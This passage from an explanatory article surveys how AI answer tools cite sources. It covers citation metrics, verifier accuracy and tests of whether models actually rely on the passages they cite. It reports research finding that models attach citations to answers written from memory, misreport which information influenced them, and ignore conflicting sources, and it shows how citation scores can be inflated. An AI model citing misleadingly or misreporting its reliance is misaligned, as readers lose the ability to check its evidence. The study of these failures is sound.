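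A statement can be false even when a real quotation supports it. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, human raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues point out that answering with a supporting quotation encourages such errors, since few documents state that Red Bull does not give people wings.

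Other true claims have no short quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting it would take a list of every president's occupations. The claim "No study has found a rise in injuries" has the same problem, and a tool can at best report where it searched and what it found.

### What replaced WebGPT and GopherCite

GopherCite attached a single quotation to each answer, which it chose after writing the answer. Raters judged its answers plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. When it declined the 30% of questions for which its own scoring model gave its answers the lowest scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

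Citation features such as Anthropic's now tie an answer to exact words in a document, as GopherCite did, and can use many passages in one answer. Deep research agents now search the web, as WebGPT did. In *O-Researcher* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026), for example, a planner splits the question into parts, several agents research them in parallel, and another model merges their findings into a report.

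Newer systems aren't always designed with as much emphasis as older ones on whether sources support the statements that cite them. O-Researcher's instructions require a citation for every key fact, but no part of the reward in its final stage of training depends on whether the cited sources support those facts. That reward is 60% for report quality (comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability), 20% for using search tools a suitable number of times, and 20% for correct formatting. Evidence was, though, one criterion a model used to select training examples for an earlier stage.

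ALCE has lasted better. Yu and colleagues used it in 2026, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts its citation measures to video and images.

### Scoring the citations

ALCE has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and divides its sources into 100-word passages. It scores answers with a verifier, φ(*passages*, *s*), which outputs 1 if the passages support statement *s* and 0 if they don't.

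**Citation recall** is the average score of an answer's statements. A statement *s* scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(*all its cited passages together*, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

**Citation precision.** A citation is irrelevant if both of these hold:

- φ(*this passage alone*, *s*) = 0
- φ(*the other cited passages together*, *s*) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

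The low-traffic answer from earlier has four statements and four citations. Document A contains the two injury counts and nothing about their cause.

| Statement | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in the zone fell by 25% [A] | 1 | A: 1 |
| The zone caused the fall [A] | 0 | A: 0 |
| Injuries on boundary roads did not rise [B][C] | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
| Most residents support the zone | 0 | none |
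| **Total** | **2 of 4** | **2 of 4** |

C scores 0 because an article about residents' views doesn't support the statement about boundary roads, and B supports that statement on its own. If the council report had attributed the fall to the zone, both scores would rise to 3 of 4, even though the evidence about the cause would be no better.

A writer can raise either score without helping the reader. Adding four sentences that each copy a line from A and cite it raises both scores to 6 of 8, but the two bad statements remain. Removing the causal statement's citation and the link to C raises precision to 2 of 2, but the reader then has no link to the report that would expose the error. If the first statement also cites two news articles that repeat the council's figures, precision rises to 4 of 6, because each article supports the statement by itself.

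The scores can also discourage writers from including a useful warning. Suppose the writer replaces both bad statements with "None of these documents shows what caused the fall." That sentence has no passage to cite, so recall is 2 of 3. Deleting the warning raises recall to 2 of 2.

Gao and colleagues tested two extreme shortcuts. Returning the top-ranked passage as the answer, and citing that passage, scored 99.4% on both measures. Returning only its first two sentences scored 98.7%. ALCE detects these shortcuts by scoring fluency and correctness separately. The whole passage scored poorly on fluency, and the two sentences contained only 19% of the known answers, compared with 40% for ChatGPT's normal answers. But outside a benchmark, a builder rarely has a list of known answers to compare with.

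A helpful citation can also lower the precision score. Suppose the statement is that injuries fell in the zone and did not rise on its boundary, and its citations are A and a review that covers both findings. A counts as irrelevant because it supports only half of the statement while the review supports all of it, even though a reader might want the original figures in A. Gao and colleagues' human annotators gave credit for partial support, which is one reason the automatic scores matched their judgements less often for precision (78%) than for recall (85%).

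Using automatic citation recall to choose answers makes it a less reliable measure. When Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall, that score rose by 8.6 points on the ambiguous factual questions, but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6. On questions that called for explanations, the gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points. A builder who selects or trains on citation recall therefore needs people to score a sample of the results.

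## Testing whether a source supports a statement

Citation recall and precision both depend on a verifier's verdicts. A tool can also run a verifier before it shows an answer, to correct or mark weak statements. Verifiers make mistakes, so a builder needs to know how many and of what kind.

### The definition of attribution

The standard definition of support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, who call it "Attributable to Identified Sources". A sentence *s*, read as of time *t*, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence:

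> According to *P*, *s*.

A sentence must be understandable by itself before it can be tested against a source. "He was 25 years old" lacks a name, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" still lacks a date. In a conversation about Harrison's first solo album, both sentences mean that he was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, so the source must support that full claim. An encyclopedia entry that gives his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports it, although the reader has to calculate his age.

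Some claims need more inference than others. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the three *Lord of the Rings* films support the claim that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but the reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. People differ in what they know and in how much inference they will accept, so careful readers sometimes disagree. Rashkin and colleagues treat the accuracy of the source *P* as a separate question.

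### Checking one statement

In the low-traffic example, the tool wrote "The zone caused the fall [A]". Document A, the council report, gives injury counts of 120 and 90 but no cause. The check has five steps:

1. Split the statement into claims. This one contains a single claim, so there is nothing to split.
2. Make the claim understandable by itself. With help from the user's question and the sentence before, it becomes "The town's low-traffic zone caused road injuries in the zone to fall by 25%."
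3. Fetch the passage. The tool needs the lines with the two counts, and also anything the report contains about causes.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it. A reports a fall and no cause, so the verdict is "not mentioned". If the report had credited the fall to a new bypass, the verdict would be "contradicted".
5. Repair or flag. The tool can look for a better source, cut the statement back to what A supports ("Injuries in the zone fell from 120 to 90; the council report gives no cause"), or leave it and mark it as unsupported.

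The fourth step is easy to get wrong in this case because the passage matches the claim on the zone and the figures, and differs only on the word "caused".

The opposite mistake is to treat "not mentioned" as "false". The zone may well have caused the fall even if the source doesn't say so. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found this mistake in models that check whether references exist. With a lookup tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 43% of real references, more than three times its rate without the tool. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to flag a reference as soon as one database has no record of it, although every database has gaps.

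Many verifiers merge "contradicted" and "not mentioned" into a single verdict of "unsupported". That is enough for computing citation recall, but a tool that repairs its answers needs to separate the two, because a contradicted claim has to change, while a claim the source doesn't mention may only need a better source.

### How splitting changes a claim

Splitting a sentence into separate claims lets a tool reject the unsupported part and keep the rest, but it can also drop a causal link or qualifier that needs checking. A model may split "Injuries fell because the council closed twelve streets" into "injuries fell" and "the council closed twelve streets". A source could support both claims without supporting the "because", which the tool would never check. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model identify how the parts of a sentence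 relate before splitting it. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to the facts they qualify.

Lost context can turn a correct statement into a false claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of John Smith, who argued for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may show that he opposes regulation in health care, and the verifier will reject a claim that wasn't in the answer. In another example, a sentence describes a man named Miller as the architect of an immigration policy. If the extracted claim is only "Miller has been described as an architect", the verifier could take a page about someone who designs buildings as support.

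Metropolitansky and Larson, who work at Microsoft, compared four methods of splitting text into claims, using answers from the company's Copilot chatbot. Between 89% and 99% of the extracted claims followed from the original text, depending on the method. The method from SAFE, a 2024 fact-checking system, scored 97%. With the worst method, about one in nine of the claims a tool checked would not follow from the answer.

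A method can score well on this measure by leaving out anything difficult. VeriScore reached 99%, but its claims covered only 56% of the checkable content. Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify also reached 99%, and its claims covered 88%.

The researchers also tested whether the missing context mattered. They had a model rewrite each claim with as much context as possible, then searched for evidence and reached a verdict on both the original and the rewritten version. The verdict changed for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the splitting method and the search engine. A builder can run the same test on a sample of claims without hiring annotators.

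Claimify discards a sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning. A tool that shows readers the answer should flag such a sentence instead, because otherwise it stays in the answer and looks as though it passed the check.

### Misreading the passage

A verifier can fail because it misses some of the evidence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,913 Japanese claims, and scores dropped when the models had to find the relevant content in longer sources or across several sources. Suppose a statement says that injuries fell in a zone and did not rise on its boundary, and cites document A for the first part and document B for the second. A verifier that reads the documents separately will reject both citations, because neither document supports the whole statement. It has to read them together, as ALCE does when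 it computes recall.

However, all four open models in the study also did worse when they saw the surrounding question and answer. This is a reason to write the necessary context into the claim rather than give the verifier the whole conversation.

Rounded numbers cause false alarms. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 labeled claims false if they involved any rounding, until the researchers changed the prompt. Fixed rules can have the same problem. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a verifier with a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In their test, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, about 0.5% of each group, so it hardly distinguished between the two.

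But in some fields a small difference in a number makes an answer wrong. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, found AI answers that gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. They estimate that comparing numbers and the strength of recommendations would have caught four of the five errors their verifier missed in a sample. A rule for comparing numbers therefore needs to distinguish rounded measurements from limits that people act on.

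Of the 59 distinct errors that Masimov and colleagues confirmed among the rejected claims, 25 were wrong thresholds or doses. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients, and only six cited a part of the guideline for something it didn't contain. Most of the errors stayed close to the guideline's wording, just as "The zone caused the fall" stays close to the council's figures. It helps to have the verifier compare specific features of the claim and the passage (the verb, any hedge, the number, the population), not just judge whether the two agree.

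Even a careful comparison of a statement with a passage can miss relevant context outside the passage. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the label "undercutter" for a passage that supports a claim until one reads the missing conditions or context. The council's injury counts would be an example if they were quoted without the town-wide fall.

### How accurate verifiers are

The basic methods date from 2023 and 2024. FActScore split long answers into small facts and measured the share that a source supported, and SAFE added a search agent to find the evidence. MiniCheck showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 as a verifier. It also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims labelled by people as supported or unsupported by a given document. Developers still use it to compare verifiers.

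The benchmark scores *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. By November 2026, the best systems had reached about 79.5%, according to Hobbs and Hinson, who sell one of them. The top five single models were all decision models, which output a probability and no text. Size made little difference. One company's model with 9 billion parameters scored 77.8%, and its version with 27 billion scored 79.5%. Developers are training even smaller verifiers, such as *ThinknCheck* (2026), which has 1 billion parameters and writes a short rationale before its verdict.

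The scores behind these averages vary widely between tasks. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 91% on a dataset that tests steps of reasoning, one of eleven in the benchmark, but only 60% on answers to questions written by experts. The other leading systems did no better on the experts' questions. A builder whose users ask specialist questions can't assume that a system with a good average will do well on them.

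Models with similar scores can also make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev, a decision model, and GPT-6 Astra, a large general model, on the same 495 claims. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, a difference too small to show which was better. But Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14%. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, and Astra cost $8.93.

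Do Rosario and Atef then sent Astra only the claims on which Jev was less confident. This cut the cost to $2.92 without changing accuracy, but the combination accepted 19% of the unsupported claims. Sending Astra a similar share of randomly chosen claims worked equally well, so Jev's confidence was little help in choosing which claims to send.

Large models can also be too strict. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 624 citations from a long report in which the researchers had planted errors. The models rejected at least 86% of each type of planted error, including reversed causes and overgeneralised findings. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their statements. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, though the differences between models in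 judging factual support were within the margin of error. All the citations came from one document, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

Combining several models changes the balance between the two kinds of mistake more than it raises the total score. Hobbs and Hinson's system uses two decision models and a general-purpose model, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the system scored 80.0% and the general-purpose model alone scored 79.6%, which is no clear difference. On news summaries of several sentences, the system caught 33 of 57 errors, while one of the decision models alone caught 21. Checking the summaries sentence by sentence accounted for about half of the claims that the system got right and that decision model got wrong.

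People provide the labels for all these tests, and they sometimes disagree with each other. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) had financial experts judge whether AI agents' claims appeared in the material the agents had gathered, and whether the claims were true. Pairs of experts agreed 93% of the time on the first question and 90% on the second. A model agreed with the experts' final labels about 92% of the time on both.

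Easy cases dominate such averages, so they don't show that a model could replace the experts. Leung and colleagues had six models label every citation, and a human reviewer ruled on the 115 factual-support cases where the models disagreed. In those cases, the models' rates of agreement with the reviewer ranged from only 43% to 67%.

### What a flag is worth

The usefulness of a verifier also depends on how many of the citations are bad. Suppose that 11 of 100 citations are bad, and that a verifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It flags 8.8 bad citations and 8.9 good ones, for a total of about 18 flags, about half of them false. Of the 82.3 citations it passes, 2.2 are bad, or 2.7%.

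In general, if *r* is the share of citations that fail, *d* the share of failures caught and *w* the share of good citations wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are false = (1 − *r*)*w* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*w*)

share of passed citations that are bad = *r*(1 − *d*) / (*r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*))

The verifier in this example is better than any that Hobbs and Hinson tested. The table applies the rates from their sample to the same 100 citations.

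| Verifier | Bad citations caught | Good citations wrongly flagged | Total flags | False flags | Bad among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 10% | 18 | 50% | 2.7% |
| One decision model | 68% | 10.5% | 17 | 56% | 4.3% |
| General-purpose model | 79.5% | 20% | 27 | 67% | 3.1% |
| Three models combined | 77.5% | 17.5% | 24 | 65% | 3.3% |

Compared with the decision model, the general-purpose model catches about 1.3 more bad citations and raises 8.7 more false flags, or nearly seven for each extra catch. This may be worthwhile if a flag only triggers another automatic search, but the more lenient decision model may be the better choice if a person has to check every flag.

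As answers improve, a larger share of a verifier's flags are false. If only 2 of the 100 citations fail, the hypothetical verifier catches 1.6 of them on average and wrongly flags 9.8 good ones, so 86% of its flags are false. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern for verifiers that look for made-up references. If 2% of references were made up, about one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best verifiers would be correct, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive.

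### Where to send human reviewers

Masimov and colleagues' cardiology study, published in November 2026, shows these errors in practice. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and checked each claim against five passages retrieved from European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the rejected claims, up to three times. The researchers tried four retrieval set-ups and ran each three times.

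They examined all 606 first-round rejections by hand. Of these, 284 (47%) were real errors, 235 were the verifier's mistakes, and 87 were claims that agreed with a different source or a different version of the guideline. Counting every rejection as a hallucination, as many evaluations do, would have roughly doubled the error count.

False flags led to new errors because the tool acted on them. Of the 49 genuine errors that the verifier was still rejecting at the end, rewriting had introduced 17 (35%). In some cases the verifier had rejected a correct claim and the model had rewritten it into a wrong one. Repair can also reduce coverage. Chaganti found that dropping weak claims, rewriting them or attaching new sources raised the share of cited claims with support, but the briefs then cited fewer of the key papers.

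The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to recheck 300 claims that the verifier had accepted, and it disputed 11. To find out what the verifier had missed, a physician then reviewed 100 of the 300 claims without seeing any model's verdict. These were the 11 disputed claims and 89 chosen at random from the other 289.

Five of the 100 claims were wrong. Three were among the 11 disputed claims (27.3%), and two were among the 89 others (2.2%). Since the sample deliberately included every disputed claim, 5% would overstate the overall rate. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

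(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%.

The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. It is wide because five errors are very few, and only one physician judged them.

A reviewer would have to read about four claims on which verifiers disagree to find an error, compared with about 45 claims on which they agree. By the earlier inequality, *p* × *L* > *c*, reviewing a disputed claim is worthwhile if the loss from an error would be more than about four times the cost of the review. For an undisputed claim, the loss would have to be more than about 45 times that cost. Human reviewers should therefore start with the disputed claims.

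By these estimates, the 289 undisputed claims contain six or seven errors, about twice as many as the 11 disputed claims do. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have tended to approve its own mistakes. A builder should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the undisputed claims, since that is the only way to estimate how many errors both models miss.

Rejections were also more reliable when checks agreed. Of the claims rejected under all four retrieval set-ups, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those rejected under only one. Repeating the check caught more errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the confirmed errors and three runs together caught 71% to 80%, though these figures leave out any error that every run missed.

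Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained genuine errors. This is far too low as an estimate of how many answers contained a mistake, because it covers only claims that the verifier was still rejecting at the end. Their own miss rate implies about 450 wrong claims among the 14,274 that the verifier had accepted, or roughly one for every four answers.

### What the source says and what is true

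The physician judged whether claims were clinically correct, whereas the verifier had judged whether the guideline passages supported them. Zhou and colleagues built *AgenticFinBench* to separate these two judgements. They put its 230 real financial questions to 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

The audit has two stages. First, a model checks whether each claim appears in the agent's trace, the record of what it retrieved and calculated. The agent's own reasoning doesn't count as evidence. Second, the model decides whether the claim is true, looking for outside evidence where the trace is insufficient or contradictory. Each claim gets one of four outcomes, depending on whether it appears in the trace and whether it is true.

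| Does the trace support the claim? | Is the claim true? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any verdict | Grounded |
| No | Evidence confirms it | Verified but ungrounded |
| No | Evidence is insufficient | Unverified |
| No | Evidence refutes it | Hallucinated |

In one case an agent wrote that the toymaker Pop Mart's shares had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, but the prices it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%. The claim was a hallucination because the trace didn't support it and the evidence refuted it.

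Depending on the system, between 43% and 91% of the ungrounded claims in the audit turned out to be true, so counting every ungrounded claim as a hallucination would have raised many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucinated claim in 0.9% of its responses, but 15% of all its claims were true without any support in its trace. An investor who only wants correct figures might not mind those claims, but they are failures in a tool meant to help people check evidence, because the reader has nothing to check them against.

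A grounded claim can be false. If a data service returns a wrong price and the agent repeats it, the audit counts the claim as grounded and records the factual error separately.

The low-traffic answer also needs separate verdicts on whether the source supports each statement and whether the statement is true. "The zone caused the fall [A]" is unsupported, but a later study with comparison streets could confirm or refute it. "Injuries in the zone fell by 25% [A]" is supported, but it could still be false if the council missed some injuries in its second count. A single tick beside each sentence can't show either case, so a tool should store the two verdicts separately and make clear which one the tick stands for.

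## Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can be correct, in that its source supports the statement, without being faithful. The model may have written the statement from memory and then cited a retrieved passage that happens to support it. A verifier can't detect this because it compares only the statement and the passage.

The table gives an example of each combination. The tool always cites document A, the council report, which gives injury counts of 120 and 90 but no cause.

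| | The model relied on A | The model did not rely on A |
|---|---|---|
| **A supports the statement** | It reads the two counts and writes "Injuries in the zone fell by 25% [A]." | It learned the 25% figure from a news story in its training data, writes the same sentence and cites A because A agrees. |
| **A does not support the statement** | It reads the counts, assumes the zone was the reason and writes "The zone caused the fall [A]." | It learned in training that such zones usually reduce injuries, writes the same sentence and cites A because A mentions the zone. |

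Within each row, the reader sees exactly the same text. Only a test of the model can tell the two columns apart.

### The experiment behind the 57% figure

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, ran the first experiment to distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. They define a faithful citation as one whose source both supports the statement and causally affected it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits.

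Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write grounded answers. For each question, the model received five short Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a phrase the model had cited, typically two to four tokens (words or pieces of words) such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. They asked the question again with the altered document among the passages and counted how often the model now cited it.

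| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Model then cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Cited by the model for something else | 829 | 55% |
| Taken at random | 1,344 | 12% |

The percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of new answers that repeated the old phrase. A document with "Emperor penguin" pasted at the end contains no information about which penguin is the tallest, so Wallat and colleagues take a citation to it as a sign that the model was matching words.

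Their abstract says that answers lack faithfulness for "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is the success rate of one kind of planted phrase, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs with ordinary documents, which have no planted phrases. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because a model could take its answer from the right passage and then attach the wrong citation marker.

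### Repeating the test in 2026

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

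When researchers planted four words in a retrieved but uncited passage, the citation moved to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the model, prompt and counting method all differ.

Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model cites the same document with nothing planted in it, a control that the original lacked. This matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. Counting citations anywhere in the answer, the rate for these documents was 79% to 90% after planting, but it was 100% without planting because the researchers had chosen documents that the model already cited. Counting only citations attached to the planted claim gave 11% to 20%.

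They then tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on one dataset. The test could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. But the agents worked from fixed passages, so the test can't rule out an effect when they search for themselves.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that their results could also mean the model was following instructions clumsily when it cited the altered passage. The prompt told it to use only the passages, and the altered one did contain some of the claim's words after planting.

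Evidence from inside a model makes word-matching more plausible. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to open a citation. That tendency depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers, which suggests that citing and answering can be partly separate processes.

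### Removing a passage

The most direct test of reliance is to remove a passage and see whether the statement becomes less likely. For statement *s* and passage *i*,

influence of *i* = ln P(*s* | all passages) − ln P(*s* | all passages except *i*)

P is the probability the model assigns to the exact words of the statement, given the question, the passages and the answer so far. A score of 0 means removing the passage doesn't change P. A score of 2.08 means removing it divides P by eight, because ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

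Take the statement "Injuries in the zone fell by 25%" and three passages, A, B and C. The table shows invented probabilities for three situations, with the influence of whatever was removed in brackets. (Real probabilities for whole sentences are usually far smaller, but only the ratio matters.)

| Removed | Only A gives the figures | A and C both give them | The model already knows the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
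| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.10 (2.08) | 0.76 (0.05) | 0.76 (0.05) |
| B | 0.80 (0) | 0.80 (0) | 0.80 (0) |
| C | 0.80 (0) | 0.78 (0.03) | 0.80 (0) |
| A and C | 0.10 (2.08) | 0.10 (2.08) | 0.74 (0.08) |

If only passage A gives the figures, removing it tests whether the model used it. If passage C repeats them, removing either passage alone has almost no effect, and a tool might wrongly conclude that the model used neither. The result is nearly the same when the model can produce the figures without either passage. Removing A and C together distinguishes the two cases. Even then, a low score shows only that the model could have produced the figures without the passages, and it may still have used them.

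The test takes one extra pass through the model for each passage. It also needs the model's probabilities, which closed frontier models don't expose, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge note in *Cited but Unused* (2026). A builder using a closed model can instead ask the question several times without the passage and count how often the same answer comes back.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can report what information they relied on. Models were given questions along with a user's suggested answer, and had to end each response by naming any supplied information they had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four tries without it.

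Nine of the eleven frontier models named an influential suggestion in 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. A tool therefore can't find out what a model relied on by asking it. The tests of frontier models covered only user suggestions, so results may differ for retrieved passages. Training can help, at least in small models. After Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of such removals, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 (chance level) to 0.86 for suggestions, and from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 for passages arguing for a false answer.

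### Changing a fact

A builder can also change a fact in the source and check whether the answer changes to match. If the builder changes the second injury count from 90 to 60 in every passage, a model that relies on those passages should report a fall of 50%. A model that still reports 25% is probably answering from memory.

Abbas and colleagues did this with six open models, mostly by changing dates. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify kept the original value. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, with 14 billion parameters. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they had written from memory, about as often as to their other claims.

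An older test also found that more capable models are often less likely to follow altered text. According to *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025), GPT-4o gave the answer stated in an altered science passage 47.5% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the much smaller Phi-3-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, at 73.9%.

The size of the change affects the result. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the largest Qwen model kept the original date 8.5% of the time, compared with 17.6% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. Presumably the model is more likely to accept a date that looks plausible. It may rely on a passage in normal use but answer from memory when an altered one looks wrong, so the test can overstate how often it ignores its sources.

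The researchers at first changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could read the original date in the title and appear to be using its memory. When they found and corrected this error, the rates roughly halved. In about a quarter of the largest Qwen model's cases, the answer gave the altered value but also gave the original one and said the source seemed wrong. That may be the best response for someone checking evidence.

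A change test works on closed models and requires generating one more complete answer for each altered fact. It also needs something that software can reliably replace, such as a number. Abbas and colleagues found a suitable number in about 70% of answers to short factual questions but only 17% of long explanations.

They argue that checking whether a passage supports an answer can't reveal whether the answer came from memory, and the verifiers they tried did no better than chance. The argument is sound for ordinary passages, which agree with the answer whether the model took it from the passage or from memory. Their experiment is weaker evidence for it, because the altered passages contradicted the answers from memory, and a verifier that compared dates should have detected the contradiction.

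### Many random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the influence of many sources at once. Their method has three steps:

1. Remove a random half, on average, of the sentences in the source material, and record the probability of the original statement. Repeat this 32 times with different random selections.
2. Convert each probability *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better.
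3. Fit a formula that predicts this number by adding up a weight for each sentence present, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the influence scores.

A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so 32 removals were enough for one context of 98 sentences. The method still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, but the passes can run in parallel, and the same removals can be used for every statement in the answer.

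Random removals handle duplicates better than single removals do. If A and C repeat each other, both are missing in about a quarter of the runs, and the formula gives each about half of their joint effect. But if ten sentences repeat the same fact, all ten are missing in only one run in 1,024, so 32 runs will probably not reveal the effect.

The method can also miss indirect reliance. If an answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source has little effect on it. A similar problem arises in deep research agents where the writing model sees another model's notes, so *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares report sentences with those notes.

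ContextCite is most useful for finding a passage that the model misread. If the source sentences that most influenced a statement don't support it, the statement is more likely to be wrong. Giving a model only the most influential sentences also helped it check its own answers. ContextCite is much less useful for detecting when a model answered from memory. When Abbas and colleagues tested it on one model, it scored 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

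### Reading internal signals

As a language model writes each word, parts of it called attention heads assign weights to the earlier words. *OmniTrace* (2026) scores sources by adding up the weights on each passage, which takes almost no extra computation if the software has saved the weights. However, an average over all heads predicts the effect of removing a passage well for some models and badly for others.

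In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead learn how much weight to give each attention head. Training takes about 64,000 passes through the model, but scoring a new answer afterwards takes less than half the time of one pass. The results are about as good as those from many removals. Since the method is trained to predict the effects of removals, it presumably shares their problems with duplicates and known facts. It also needs access to the model's internals.

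Abbas and colleagues had more success comparing the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without the passages. This method averaged 0.79 on the same scale, but even at its best, more than half of its flags were false. The signal mostly reflects what the model could recall without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could recall 220 of the tested values, but it answered from memory for only 29 of them when given the altered passages.

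### Does it matter to the reader?

One side of the dispute holds that a reader who can see that the source supports the claim need not care how the model arrived at it. A doctor who knows a dose and looks up a reference before writing it down has done nothing wrong. An answer from memory can even be stronger evidence. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a model would have given the same answer anyway, it independently confirms the information it received, whereas a model that merely repeats the information adds nothing. (The confirmation is worth less if the model learned the fact from the same source in training.)

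This argument holds for single facts that the reader will check, such as a date, a quotation or the two injury counts. The reader can see from the passage what the source says and judge whether to trust it.

The other side replies that a model which writes from memory and adds citations afterwards will pick sources that agree with it, ignore those that don't, and fail where its memory is out of date. There is some evidence that models ignore contrary sources. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet failed to report the claim as written for about a third of the documents that made a conflicting claim, compared with about 1% of those that made a confirming one. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) concludes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered scientific questions mostly from memory when the retrieved text was poor. But it bases this on low support scores, which could also come from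 misreading.

A support check often catches claims the model makes from outdated memory, because a current source will contradict them. The check fails when the search also returns an old page that supports the claim and the model cites that page.

The second argument therefore applies to answers that a reader can't check one passage at a time. These include summaries of conflicting studies, answers that change over time, and answers that have to come from a particular contract or patient record. It also applies when readers don't open the sources. Before releasing such a tool, a builder can change facts in a sample of documents and count how many of the tool's answers change to match.

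Faithful citations don't guarantee a balanced answer. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that a research agent's early findings affect what it searches for next, so it may read a one-sided selection of documents.

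## Helping people check the reasoning

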